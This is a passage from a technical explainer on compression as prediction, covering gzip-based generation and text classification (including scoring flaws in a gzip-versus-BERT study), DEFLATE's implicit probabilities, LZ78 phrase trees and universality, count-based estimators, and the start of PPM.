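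Another difficulty is that a compressor's code lengths may not define consistent probabilities. If 2^(−L(x)) is the probability that the data begins with x, it must equal the sum of the probabilities of x followed by each possible symbol. Real compressors don't meet this condition. In Raschka's examples, gzip compresses "some text some text some text" to 33 bytes, and adding a space and a second copy of the whole phrase still gives 33 bytes. The two strings therefore have the same weight, which would be consistent only if no other continuation were possible. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores makes the probabilities add up to one at each step, but their product over a file no longer corresponds to the file's code length, so the resulting predictor is not quite the same model as the compressor.

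Finally, the rule tests only one byte ahead. gzip saves most of its space on long repeats, and it never copies a repeat shorter than three bytes. The first byte of a repeat may therefore compress no better than any other byte, even if gzip could encode the next fifty in very few bits. Testing every possible three-byte continuation would reveal more of these savings but would take 16.8 million compressions for each prediction.

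### Using gzip to generate data

Delétang and colleagues tested the rule by using gzip to continue pieces of text, images and sound. At each step, they compressed the data so far with each possible next byte appended, converted the compressed lengths into probabilities, and sampled a byte from them. They then added that byte to the data and repeated the process. For comparison, they sampled from Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, trained mainly on text. Chinchilla gives probabilities directly, so its output needed no conversion.

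For text, gzip and Chinchilla each received 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords and then produced 100 more. The excerpt ended with the words "he or", in the middle of a sentence about hereditary peers who also hold a life peerage. One of Chinchilla's continuations begins "she may choose which title to use", which is grammatical and on topic. The gzip samples are mostly jumbled letters, with an occasional short word such as "are".

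The image test used a greyscale photograph 500 pixels wide and 290 high. gzip and Chinchilla each received the left half of every row and generated the right half without seeing the rows above or below. Chinchilla's rows began plausibly and got worse towards the right as errors accumulated. gzip's output was much noisier, and neither program produced a coherent picture. In the sound test, the programs received 1,024 bytes of recorded speech and generated another 1,024. Chinchilla's output tended to loop.

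The researchers judged the samples by eye and gave no numerical score for their quality. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to gzip, whose samples suffer from the rough conversion as well as from its weak model of the data. The researchers expected that looking several bytes ahead would improve the samples. A context of about two kilobytes also gave gzip little to copy from. The experiment shows that a compressor can generate data, but not how much of the noise comes from gzip's own model.

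Delétang and colleagues note that better compression does not strongly guarantee better samples. Log loss measures how well a model predicts each symbol of real data given the correct context, but when the model generates data, its own mistakes become part of the context.

### Classifying documents by code length

Whole bytes and short-sightedness matter less if we use the compressor only to score complete documents. Suppose there is one predictive model for sports articles and another for business articles. The model that encodes a new article in fewer bits gives it a higher probability, so the article probably belongs to that model's category. If one category is more common, we can account for this by adding log₂(1/p) bits to each code length, where p is the corresponding category's share of articles.

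In *Text categorization using compression models*, Frank, Chui and Witten (2000) tested this approach with prediction by partial matching (PPM), a compressor that predicts each character from statistics about the few characters before it. They built models from articles whose categories were known and compared how well the models compressed new ones. They list several attractions of the approach: it uses the whole document instead of a selection of words, needs no definition of where words begin and end, treats different forms of a word alike, can pick up phrases, and works on any kind of file.

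PPM did not match the best machine-learning methods of the time, and Frank and colleagues did not think another compressor would do much better. Sometimes a single word decides whether an article belongs to a category, but a compressor has no way to give that word more weight than the rest. In a hypothetical article of 2,000 characters that needs about 4,000 bits, the decisive word might save 10 bits under the right model, but a difference of only 1% on the rest of the text, perhaps because of the writer's style, would amount to 40 bits. Machine-learning methods that train on the category labels can ignore such irrelevant differences.

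### gzip and nearest neighbours

The idea attracted far more attention in 2023, when Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *“Low-Resource” Text Classification*, reported that gzip could compete with neural networks. Their method has no trained model at all. It compares texts using the normalised compression distance (NCD), where C is the compressed length and xy is the two texts joined together:

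NCD = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ (the larger of C(x) and C(y))

If y resembles x, gzip can encode much of y by referring back to x, so C(xy) is only slightly larger than C(x) and the distance is close to 0. If the texts have nothing in common, the distance should be close to 1. To classify a new text, the program calculates its distance to every text in the training set, finds the k nearest, and chooses their most common label. The method fits in 14 lines of Python.

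The header distorts this distance for short texts. In Raschka's examples, "hello world" compresses to 31 bytes, "some text some text some text" to 33, and the two joined to 43. The distance is (43 − 31) / 33, or 0.36, which suggests that the phrases are quite similar. Without the 18 fixed bytes, the lengths are 13, 15 and 25, and the distance is 0.80.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on twelve datasets. On AG News, a set of short news items in four categories, they reported 93.7% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for BERT, a 109-million-parameter language model that they had trained further on the same task. gzip was more accurate than BERT on all five datasets chosen to be unlike BERT's original training text. Four were in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi, Filipino and Swahili, and the fifth was Chinese news in Latin letters. gzip also did better than the neural networks on these datasets when each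 category had only five labelled examples.

### How the ties were scored

The method used the two nearest neighbours, so there was a tie whenever their labels differed. Ken Schutte's *Reimplentation of npc_gzip of gzip + knn* found that the original code counted a tie as correct if either label was right, but a real classifier has to choose one label without knowing the answer.

Sinai (2023) reproduced the AG News result and measured the effect of ties. Of the 7,600 test items, the program classified 6,003 correctly without a tie. Another 1,253 were ties, 1,117 of which included the correct label. Counting all 1,117 as correct gives the published accuracy of 93.7%. Choosing at random would get about half of them right, which gives 86.3%. The best result Sinai found with fair scoring was 90.0%, using ten neighbours. That would have moved gzip from third to eighth place among the 14 methods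 in the original comparison, and random choice with two neighbours would have put it eleventh. Most of the ties were between business and technology, on items about companies such as Microsoft and Intel that could reasonably belong to either.

Schutte also found that some test texts were in the training data. This is a particular problem for a nearest-neighbour method, because an exact copy of a text will usually be its nearest neighbour. The table combines Schutte's figures for gzip with the BERT accuracies that Jiang and colleagues reported:

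| Dataset | Distinct test texts also in the training set | gzip, either of two labels may be right | gzip, single nearest neighbour | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 23.8% | 89.1% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| Kirundi news | 90.4% | 90.6% | 85.8% | 87.9% |
| Filipino, dengue | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| Swahili news | 0.5% | 92.7% | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| Chinese news in Latin letters | 0% | 97.3% | 95.1% | 95.2% |

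With fair scoring, gzip beats BERT only on the Filipino dataset, where the training and test texts are the same. Raschka notes that this overlap affects all the methods to some extent, so it doesn't by itself explain gzip's lead. On the other four datasets, gzip's lead came from how ties were scored.

The paper's main author replied to the criticism on GitHub. Sinai links to the reply and describes it as a defence of the scoring, but considers the scoring unfair because the competing methods did not get the same advantage.

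### Counting words instead

Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, asked whether the method needed a compressor. A "bag of words" records which words a text contains, or how often, but not their order. Opitz took the set of words longer than three letters in each text and defined the distance between two texts as one minus the fraction of their combined distinct words that appear in both. He then used this distance in place of NCD in the same nearest-neighbour program.

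With ties scored fairly, the word distance averaged 74.4% over seven datasets and gzip averaged 73.0%. The word distance did better on five of them and was also much faster. With 100 training examples per category from AG News, it processed the test set in 8 seconds, while gzip took 245.

A simple classifier trained on word counts did much better than either, averaging 87.8%, almost the same as BERT's 88.1%. Gzip was supposed to be strongest on very small training sets. With five examples per category and a single nearest neighbour, it still beat BERT on Kinyarwanda and Swahili news, but the word-count classifier beat both methods on those two datasets and on Kirundi.

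Gzip probably sorts news by topic well in large part because texts on the same topic repeat the same names and terms, and gzip finds these repeats. It does worse at judging whether a review is favourable, which depends much more on a few words. On film reviews, Raschka got 71.9% with gzip after correcting the treatment of ties, compared with 89.9% for a classifier based on word counts. Sinai found a similar gap on Amazon reviews, with 79.4% for gzip and 89.6% for word counts. These results fit the explanation that Frank and colleagues gave in 2000.

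### Where compression still helps

Compression has a clearer advantage on data without obvious words. In *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026) compared several compressors, and several ways of using them, against simple conventional classifiers. Besides NCD, they tested a measure that joins all the training examples of a category into one long string B and computes C(Bx) − C(B), the number of extra bytes needed to compress a new example x. This requires one comparison per category instead of one per training example. When the strings compared with x all have the same compressed length, both measures pick the same match, because each then depends only on the compressed length of the joined strings.

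The table gives the accuracy of the best compression method and of the best conventional one:

| Data | 10 examples per category: compression / conventional | Full training set: compression / conventional |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 51.3% / 50.9% | 90.6% / 92.7% |
| Android malware | 76.6% / 54.0% | 93.6% / 85.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 73.3% / 75.5% | 38.5% / 96.9% |

The conventional malware classifiers used counts of four-byte sequences. A Lempel–Ziv coder such as gzip can pick up repeated sequences of any length, and Hurwitz and colleagues suggest this is why it did better. They tried many combinations of settings and reported the best, so the figures for compression are probably somewhat optimistic, but that alone doesn't explain an advantage of more than 20 percentage points with ten examples.

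Accuracy on handwritten digits can depend heavily on how the program combines two examples. Two handwritten sevens rarely contain the same sequence of bytes, so placing one image after the other gives a compressor almost nothing to reuse. In one comparison, adding the images together pixel by pixel instead raised accuracy from 27% to 85%. Long files are also a problem because gzip can refer back only 32 kilobytes. If the first file is longer than that, gzip can't use its beginning when compressing the second.

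A better compressor does not always give better distances. Running the compressor Zstandard at a higher effort level improved accuracy in 82 of 110 combinations of settings, by an average of 1.6 percentage points. But when *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* (2024) replaced gzip with language models and arithmetic coding, accuracy did not rise with compression. Hurwitz and colleagues think this is probably because two unrelated texts joined together look unlike anything in a language model's training data, which makes its predictions less reliable.

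The definition of NCD suggests another possible reason. The distance depends on how much one text helps to compress the other, and a language model can already predict ordinary English well without the first text. gzip starts each file with no information about English, so when it encodes a name or phrase in the second text by copying, the saving comes entirely from the preceding text.

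## The probability model inside gzip

gzip never calculates a probability for the next byte. Its predictions are implicit in DEFLATE, the format of its compressed data, which Phil Katz designed and Deutsch (1996), in *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*, described in full. The format fixes how many bits each part of a file can take, so the specification also shows which files gzip treats as probable.

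### Literals and copies

A DEFLATE file consists of blocks, and a compressed block is a list of literals and copies. A literal is one byte. For a copy, the decoder goes back a given distance in the text it has already produced and repeats a given number of bytes from there. The length can be 3 to 258 bytes and the distance 1 to 32,768 bytes, so the decoder needs to keep only the last 32 kilobytes, called the window. The length can exceed the distance, in which case the copy repeats bytes it has just produced. If the last two bytes were XY, a copy of length 5 and distance 2 adds XYXYX, and a run of a thousand spaces needs only one literal and four copies.

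This scheme is a version of LZ77, named after Ziv and Lempel's 1977 paper, *A Universal Algorithm for Sequential Data Compression*. DEFLATE adds Huffman coding. It puts literals and lengths into a single alphabet of 286 symbols: the 256 byte values, a symbol for the end of the block, and 29 symbols for lengths. Each length from 3 to 10 has its own symbol. Most longer lengths share a symbol with their neighbours, and extra bits pick out the exact one. Each length is followed by a distance from a separate alphabet of 30 symbols, which works the same way. For example, distance symbol 5 covers distances 7 and 8 and needs one extra bit.

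For each block, the encoder can use the fixed Huffman tables defined by the format, or build tables for that block and send them before the data. It can also store the block uncompressed, which limits the growth of incompressible files to about 0.015%.

### Encoding "abracadabra"

In the fixed tables, a literal takes 8 bits if its byte value is below 144, which includes all unaccented English letters. Lengths up to 114 take 7 bits and distances take 5, plus any extra bits. The word "abracadabra" ends with the same four letters it starts with, so an encoder can write it like this:

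| Element | Bits |
|---|---|
| Seven literals: a, b, r, a, c, a, d | 7 × 8 = 56 |
| Length 4 | 7 |
| Distance 7 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Total | 69 |

The copy takes 13 bits, while four more literals would take 32. Three bits at the start of the block and seven for the end-of-block symbol bring the total to 79 bits, or ten bytes, which is one byte less than the original. (gzip's 18 bytes of wrapping more than cancel the gain.)

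A code length of 13 bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻¹³, or one in 8,192. Four literals have a probability of 2⁻³², or one in 4.3 billion. Because "abra" occurred seven bytes earlier, the format makes it about half a million times more probable than it would otherwise be.

### What the tables treat as probable

Applying the same conversion to the whole fixed table, we can add up 2 to the minus the codeword length for each group of symbols. The next element is a literal with probability 78.1%, a copy with probability 20.3%, and the end of the block with probability 0.8%. The remaining 0.8% belongs to two codewords that never occur. The table gives the letter *e* and the tilde the same probability.

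The fixed tables assign higher probabilities to shorter distances, and so to repeats of more recent strings. A distance of 7 has a probability of 1/64, a distance of 1,000 has 1/8,192, and a distance of 30,000 has 1/262,144, so the probability is roughly inversely proportional to the distance. A three-byte copy from more than 16,384 bytes back takes 25 bits, one more than three literals.

Tables built from a block's own symbol counts can fit its contents better. The encoder has to send only the codeword lengths, because the format determines the codewords from them. Shorter codewords come first, and codewords of equal length follow the order of the alphabet. For the symbols A, B, C and D, the lengths 2, 1, 3 and 3 determine the codewords 10, 0, 110 and 111. The encoder then compresses the list of lengths with another Huffman code. When the data's statistics change, it can start a new block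 with new tables, although copies can still refer to data in earlier blocks.

With per-block tables, a codeword can be as short as one bit. A copy of 258 bytes can then take only two bits, one for the length and one for the distance. This is gzip's best case, so even a file of all zeros shrinks by a factor of at most 1,032.

Under gzip's model, strings from the last 32 kilobytes will often recur exactly, and every byte outside such a repeat is an independent draw from one table of frequencies. The previous letter doesn't affect how many bits a literal takes, so a literal *u* takes as many bits after *q* as after any other letter. Deutsch reports that English text shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3, or to between 2.7 and 3.2 bits per byte.

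### Where gzip wastes probability

Many different DEFLATE files decode to the same text. With fixed tables and a single block, there are four ways to write the last four letters of "abracadabra":

| Encoding of the final "abra" | Bits |
|---|---|
| Copy "abra" | 13 |
| Copy "abr", then literal a | 21 |
| Literal a, then copy "bra" | 21 |
| Four literals | 32 |

An encoder uses only one of them, so the probability of the other three is wasted. In this case the loss is tiny, because the three together have less than 1% of the probability of the best one.

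The loss is greater for common strings. Suppose a four-letter string occurs every 164 bytes, or about 200 times in the window. Copying the most recent occurrence takes 18 bits with the fixed tables. Copying any other occurrence would produce the same text, and the combined probability of all these copies is 6.6 times that of the most recent one alone. A code that avoided this duplication would save about 2.7 of the 18 bits.

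Some elements cannot follow others, yet the tables still reserve codewords for them. In "abracadabra", the first "abra" is followed by a *c*. If the second "abra" were also followed by a *c*, an encoder that always takes the longest match would copy five letters instead of four. A literal *c* therefore cannot follow the four-letter copy, but the tables still give it a probability of 1/256.

The format does not specify how the encoder should find copies. Deutsch recommends an index of three-byte sequences. The encoder looks up the next three bytes, compares the earlier places where they occurred, starting with the most recent, and takes the longest match. It can stop after a certain number of places to save time, and it can check whether a longer match begins one byte later and, if so, write the current byte as a literal first. These choices change the code length of a file, so the same program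 has a slightly different implied distribution at each effort setting. Zopfli, which Google released in 2013, searches much more thoroughly and produces smaller files that ordinary gzip decoders can read, but it is far slower.

A better search can't exploit regularities that the format can't express. Suppose a 100-byte passage recurs after 1,000 bytes. With the fixed tables, an exact repeat takes 24 bits. If the 51st byte is different, the encoder needs two copies with a literal between them, for a total of 54 bits. Stating the position of the change and the new byte would add only about 15 bits, but DEFLATE has no such instruction, and the second copy must repeat the full distance. If a passage differs from an earlier one at every third byte, the encoder can't copy any of it from there, because no three consecutive bytes match. It also can't copy a lower-case phrase from the text when a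 heading repeats it in capitals.

Grammar doesn't help gzip compress text either, except through repeated phrases. A plural subject makes a plural verb more likely, even if the two words have never appeared together, but gzip can't use this because there is no earlier string to copy.

### LZ78 and its phrases

A second method, LZ78, is easier to analyse because its code lengths correspond to explicit next-symbol probabilities. It comes from Ziv and Lempel (1978), in *Compression of individual sequences via variable-rate coding*. LZ78 has no sliding window. The encoder cuts the text into phrases, each of which is the shortest string that is not already a phrase. Ryu (2025), in *Universal RoShamBo Machine via Universal Probability*, gives the example of ABRACADABRA, which becomes

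A, B, R, AC, AD, AB, RA

Each new phrase is an earlier phrase (or nothing) plus one symbol, so the encoder sends the number of the earlier phrase and the new symbol. AC is sent as "phrase 1, then C". Phrases grow slowly, so the second "ABRA" takes two phrases, AB and RA, whereas DEFLATE copies it in one piece.

By 1983, Glen Langdon and Jorma Rissanen had shown how to find the probability model that LZ78 uses implicitly. *The Lempel-Ziv Algorithms* (2004), a set of lecture slides, lists the lack of an explicit model as one of the attractions of both Lempel-Ziv methods.

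### Reading probabilities from the phrase tree

Rissanen (1983), in *A Universal Data Compression System*, uses the binary string 010100010, which LZ78 cuts into the phrases 0, 1, 01, 00 and 010. The predictor keeps these phrases in a tree:

1. The tree starts as a root with two branches, 0 and 1. The end points of the branches are its leaves.
2. The predictor starts at the root and follows the branch for each symbol it reads until it reaches a leaf. The symbols along the way form a phrase.
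3. It gives that leaf two new branches, 0 and 1, and returns to the root.

Each phrase replaces one leaf with two, so after five phrases the tree has seven leaves: 000, 001, 0100, 0101, 011, 10 and 11. These are the only strings that can be the next phrase. The model treats them as equally probable, so each has a probability of 1/7. The probability of the next symbol is then the share of the remaining leaves that lie on that symbol's branch:

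| Current phrase so far | Leaves if next is 0 | Leaves if next is 1 | P(0) | P(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 5 | 2 | 5/7 | 2/7 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 01 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 00 or 010 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the string continues with 011, the three symbols have probabilities 5/7, 3/5 and 1/3, which multiply to 1/7. *A note on the Ziv* (Langdon, 1983) expresses the same rule in bits, with each symbol's code length equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the count before it to the count after it. Here the code lengths are 0.49, 0.74 and 1.58 bits, or 2.81 in total.

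The first phrase was one of two possible strings, the second was one of three, and so on. The probability of the whole string is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/6 = 1/720, and its ideal code length is 9.5 bits. This saves nothing over the original nine bits, because the tree has had very little data to learn from.

Ziv and Lempel's own code takes 13 bits for the same string. When the fifth phrase begins, there are five earlier phrases, counting the empty one, and two symbols that could come next, which makes ten pairs. But the tree has only six leaves, so four of the pairs never occur. As the tree grows, the share of unused pairs approaches one half. Rissanen concludes that an arithmetic coder using the tree's probabilities saves about one bit per phrase.

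### LZ78 as a predictor that counts

*Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Feder, Merhav and Gutman, 1992) explains the tree's probabilities in terms of counts. In the example, four of the five phrases began with 0 and one began with 1. Adding one to each count gives 0 a probability of (4 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2) = 5/7, as in the table. The same rule holds at every point in the tree. LZ78 uses the part of the current phrase it has already read as the context, and counts how often each symbol has followed in that context before.

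Sagan and Weissman (2024), in *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments*, generalise this rule. For an alphabet of A symbols, one version of their predictor gives symbol *a* the probability

P(a | context) = (N(a) + γ) ÷ (N + γA)

where N(a) is the number of times *a* has followed in this context, N is the total for all symbols, and γ is a positive number. Setting γ to 1/(A − 1) reproduces the leaf counts.

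The choice of γ matters most when counts are small. Suppose a context has occurred once in a file of bytes, followed by *e*. With γ = 1/255, the leaf-counting rule gives *e* a probability of 50.1% the next time. With γ = 1/2, which is nearly optimal for worst-case sequences in the long run, the probability is 1.2%. Sagan and Weissman prove that the difference disappears in the limit. For any fixed γ between 0 and 1, and for a much wider family of rules, the log loss per symbol approaches the LZ78 code length per symbol, uniformly over all sequences.

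All these predictors lose their context whenever a phrase ends. If a phrase ends in *q*, the predictor returns to the root and predicts the next letter from the first letters of earlier phrases, ignoring the *q*. Sagan and Weissman had to work around this when they used the method to generate text. Their program trains a tree on sample text and draws characters from its probabilities. When it reaches a leaf or returns to the root, it traces the last few characters through the tree again to find a useful context. Sagan and Weissman don't expect such methods to match neural networks trained on the same data, but they need much less computation.

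A rock-paper-scissors program by Emin Martinian uses this predictor to guess a human opponent's next move, and Ryu reports that the program is quite hard to beat. Success in such a game depends on how often the best guess is right, and Feder and colleagues show that compressed size doesn't determine this. If a binary sequence compresses to half its length, half its bits might be coin tosses and the rest perfectly predictable, so the best predictor would be wrong 25% of the time. But the sequence could also compress that much if every bit were predictable with 89% confidence, and the error rate would then be only 11%.

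### The universality theorem

The best-known theoretical result about these methods is that, for every stationary ergodic source, the LZ78 code length per symbol approaches the source's entropy rate as the file grows. A source is stationary if its statistics don't change over time, and its entropy rate is the entropy per symbol of very long stretches of its output. Cover and Thomas prove the theorem in chapter 13 of the textbook *Elements of Information Theory*. Codes that approach the entropy rate without prior knowledge of the source, as LZ78 does, are called universal.

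The proof compares LZ78 with Markov models, which predict each symbol from a fixed number k of preceding symbols. If LZ78 cuts a file of n bits into c phrases, its code length is roughly c × log₂ c bits, because it picks each phrase from at most c + 1 leaves.

1. All the phrases are different, and there are only two strings of one bit, four of two bits, and so on. Phrases must therefore get longer, and c can't be much larger than n ÷ log₂ n.
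2. Sort the phrases into groups with the same length and the same k symbols before them. Within a group, a Markov model's probabilities for the different phrases add up to at most one. If there are g phrases, their average probability is at most 1/g, so the model needs at least g × log₂ g bits to encode them all.
3. Adding up these minimums for all groups gives almost c × log₂ c. The shortfall is at most the number of bits needed to state which group each phrase belongs to. Because phrases get longer and longer, this number becomes negligible compared with n.

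In the limit, no Markov model can compress better than LZ78, however large its order k. As k increases, the best Markov model for a stationary source approaches the entropy rate, so LZ78 must reach it too.

Ziv and Lempel's 1978 result applies to any single infinite sequence, without assuming a random source. It compares LZ78 with every finite-memory encoder, even one designed for that sequence. Sagan and Weissman prove the equivalent result for prediction and show that LZ78 sometimes does strictly better than any finite-memory predictor. One example is a sequence in which each phrase repeats the previous one and adds a random bit, such as 1, 10, 100, 1001. A million symbols contain only about 1,400 phrases, and nearly everything except the last bit of each phrase becomes predictable. The log loss of LZ78 approaches zero, while that of a finite-memory predictor stays at one bit per symbol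 because it can't store the ever-longer phrases.

### How slowly it converges

Ryu gives the rate at which LZ78 approaches the best Markov model. The excess code length per symbol is at most proportional to log log n ÷ log n, which Ryu calls "extremely slow". A coder that only has to learn the bias of a coin has an excess proportional to log n ÷ n. Without the constants, the two rates compare as follows:

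| Symbols in the file | log₂ n ÷ n | log₂ log₂ n ÷ log₂ n |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| One million | 0.00002 | 0.22 |
| One billion | 0.00000003 | 0.16 |
| One trillion | 0.00000000004 | 0.13 |

Ryu's full formula limits the excess to about c × (k + log₂(n/c + 1) + 1.44) bits. For a million bits (n) split into 50,000 phrases (c) and a Markov model with k = 1, the limit is 0.34 bits per symbol, or about a third of the uncompressed size. Many files have a smaller excess, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

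The rate is slow because LZ78 keeps adding contexts. Feder and colleagues describe it as a Markov model whose k grows with the logarithm of c. A million bits produce up to about 50,000 contexts, so LZ78 estimates each context's probabilities from an average of only 20 symbols. A trillion bits produce up to about 25 billion contexts, with an average of 40 symbols each. Most of the additional data goes into new contexts, so the estimates remain rough. Feder and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for guessing the next symbol than for compressing, with an excess error rate proportional to 1 ÷ √(log n).

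Convergence is slow because the method covers so many sources. The coin-learning coder converges quickly if the data is a series of independent tosses, but on other data its excess over the best possible code may never disappear.

### What the theorem means for a real file

A guarantee about the limit does not constrain how well a coder compresses a finite file. For example, a coder that stores the first trillion bytes uncompressed and uses LZ78 after that is also universal, but it would not shorten any file smaller than a trillion bytes.

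Gzip is not guaranteed to approach the entropy rate, even on arbitrarily long files. A version of the theorem exists for LZ77, but it requires the window to grow without bound, and gzip's window stays at 32 kilobytes. Suppose a source repeats the same 40 kilobytes of random bytes forever. Its entropy rate is zero, since everything after the first 40 kilobytes is predictable. But by the time a byte recurs, the earlier copy has left the window, so gzip saves almost nothing however long the file gets.

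Rissanen made a similar criticism of LZ78 in 1983, with the example of a black-and-white document scanned row by row. The colour of a point depends strongly on the point directly above it, but in a document 2,000 points wide, that point is 2,000 symbols back. A phrase would have to be about that long before LZ78 could use the connection, and the document would end well before then. Scanning ten rows at a time doesn't solve the problem, because each column of ten points is then one of 1,024 possible symbols, and the document ends before LZ78 can learn how neighbouring columns are related. Rissanen concluded that LZ78 could not reach "even the vicinity of the ultimate compression" on such data within the length of any actual file. DEFLATE does somewhat better on such a scan because it can copy a stretch of the row above, but only where at least three bytes, or 24 points, match exactly.

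MacKay's textbook raises the same objection more generally. Lempel–Ziv coders learn only by memorising strings, and a source may have so many typical strings that no realistic file is long enough to contain them. One example is a telephone list in which every line gives an old number and a new one, such as 413-0926:750-1184. If the digits are random, each line contains 14 × 3.32 = 46.5 bits of information. The hyphens, the colon and the line break carry none because they always come in the same places.

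A program that tracks its position in the line could learn this pattern within a few lines. A Lempel–Ziv coder has to learn separately that a hyphen follows ":750", ":751", and so on for a thousand cases. A table of character frequencies, which gzip uses for literals, needs at least 66 bits per line. Copying earlier text hardly helps, because the last occurrence of a string such as "750-" is typically thousands of bytes back, and pointing to it takes about as many bits as writing it out.

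MacKay attributes the practical success of Lempel–Ziv coders to a property of ordinary files, which often contain many repetitions of the same short sequences.

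## Compressors that count and mix predictions

A family of compressors falls between gzip and large language models. These compressors calculate a probability for every symbol and pass it to an arithmetic coder. They start each file with almost no information about it and update their models as they process it. The decoder makes the same updates as the encoder, so the compressed file doesn't have to include a model. The simplest of these compressors only count symbols, while the best combine hundreds or thousands of predictions using a small neural network that trains during compression.

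### Estimating a probability from counts

Suppose a file of zeros and ones has contained *a* zeros and *b* ones so far. The obvious estimate of the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is b/(a + b), but this gives a probability of zero to any symbol that hasn't occurred yet. Laplace's rule avoids the problem by adding one to each count, while the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator adds one half:

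Laplace: P(1) = (b + 1) ÷ (a + b + 2)

KT: P(1) = (b + ½) ÷ (a + b + 1)

After five zeros and no ones, Laplace's rule assigns a probability of 1/7 to the next symbol being a 1, and KT assigns 1/12. For a two-symbol alphabet, Sagan and Weissman's LZ78 rule is the same as Laplace's rule when γ = 1 and the same as KT when γ = ½.

Both rules are Bayesian averages over all possible coins. If a coin produces ones with probability θ, a particular string of *a* zeros and *b* ones has probability (1 − θ)ᵃθᵇ. Since θ is unknown, we can average this over every θ from 0 to 1. Giving all values equal weight leads to

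∫ (1 − θ)ᵃθᵇ dθ = a! b! ÷ (a + b + 1)!

If the next symbol is a 1, *b* goes up by one. Dividing the new average by the old average gives (b + 1) ÷ (a + b + 2), which is Laplace's rule.

KT comes from the same calculation with a weight of 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))), which favours coins that nearly always land the same way. About 13% of the weight lies within one percentage point of 0 or 1, compared with 2% under equal weighting. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Universal compression*, lecture notes from 2016, points out that the result of equal weighting depends on how the coin is described, because weighting all values of √θ or θ¹⁰ equally would give a different average. The KT weighting, a Jeffreys prior, gives the same average whichever description is used.

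The table shows how many bits each rule needs for 100 symbols. The best fixed bias is the single value of θ that someone would choose after seeing the whole file.

| File | Best fixed bias | Laplace | KT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 zeros, 50 ones | 100 | 103.0 | 103.7 |
| 90 zeros, 10 ones | 46.9 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| 100 zeros | 0 | 6.7 | 4.1 |

The order of the symbols doesn't affect the code length. For 100 symbols, Laplace's rule makes all 101 possible counts of ones equally likely, and all arrangements with the same count equally likely. There are 1.73 × 10¹³ ways to place ten ones among 100 symbols, so the sequence in the middle row takes log₂ 101 + log₂(1.73 × 10¹³), or 6.7 + 44.0 bits.

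The difference from the best fixed bias is the redundancy, which *Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998) defines as the extra loss from not knowing the source. In the middle row it is 3.7 bits, close to ½ log₂ 100 ≈ 3.3. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) proves that KT's redundancy never exceeds ½ log₂ n + 1 bits, which is 4.3 here. Laplace's rule has no such limit, as the last row shows.

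The last row matters in practice because many contexts in real files have only ever had one continuation. *Data Compression Explained* (Mahoney, 2013) describes an estimator that gives that continuation a higher probability than KT does. After ten zeros, it gives a 1 a probability of 1.1%, compared with 4.5% for KT. A run of zeros then takes at most two bits to encode, however long it is, but the first 1 after it takes more bits than with KT.

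### What it costs to average over models

The same kind of averaging works for any set of models. Let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be models that each give the whole file x a probability, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be positive weights that add up to one. The mixture of the models is

M(x) = w₁Q₁(x) + w₂Q₂(x) + …

No term is negative, so M(x) is at least as large as any one of them, wᵢQᵢ(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the mixture bound:

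−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ Qᵢ(x) + log₂(1/wᵢ)

The mixture's output is therefore at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits longer than that of any model i, including the best one. With a thousand equally weighted models, that is at most ten extra bits for the whole file, even if the file is a gigabyte long. The bound holds for any file, whatever its source.

A coder can compute the mixture one symbol at a time. It multiplies each model's starting weight by the probability that model gave to the data so far, rescales the results to add up to one, and uses them as weights to average the models' predictions. Suppose one model gives every 0 a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.5, and both start with a weight of ½. After five zeros, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, and the mixture gives the next 0 a probability of 0.88.

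The coin average contains infinitely many models, so no single bias has a positive weight. But after n symbols, every bias within about 1/√n of the best one predicts the data nearly as well. Together these biases have a weight proportional to 1/√n, so the average needs about log₂ √n, or ½ log₂ n, more bits than the best bias, plus a constant.

Rissanen proved in 1984 that no code can do much better. For a class of sources with k adjustable probabilities, or parameters, the average redundancy is at least about (k/2) log₂ n bits for nearly all parameter values. The MIT notes trace this bound to the fact that the smallest redundancy a code can guarantee across a class equals the most information a file can carry about the parameters. A file of n tosses determines a coin's bias to within about 1/√n, which singles out one of roughly √n distinguishable values and so provides ½ log₂ n bits for each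 parameter.

The limit on redundancy therefore rises quickly with context length. A model of binary data that uses the previous ten bits has 1,024 contexts and must estimate a separate probability for each. On a million-bit file, the KT limit on its redundancy is about 6,100 bits. With 16 preceding bits there are 65,536 contexts, and the limit rises to about 194,000 bits, nearly a fifth of the file. Longer contexts improve compression only if their better predictions save more bits than the extra redundancy adds, which a compressor can't determine in advance.

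### Prediction by partial matching

In 1984, John Cleary and Ian Witten published PPM, the method Frank and colleagues used to classify news articles. PPM uses the last few bytes to assign a probability to each of the 256 possible next bytes. It starts with the longest context it has seen before and falls back to shorter ones when necessary.

For each context, PPM counts the bytes that have followed it and reserves some probability for an "escape" to a context one byte shorter. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Predictive Coding with PAQ* (Knoll and de Freitas, 2011) lists the counts for "abracadabra" with contexts of up to two letters. In this version, the escape's count is the number of different letters that have followed the context. The string ends in "ra", which has occurred once before, followed by *c*, so *c* and the escape each have a count of 1 and a probability of 1/2.

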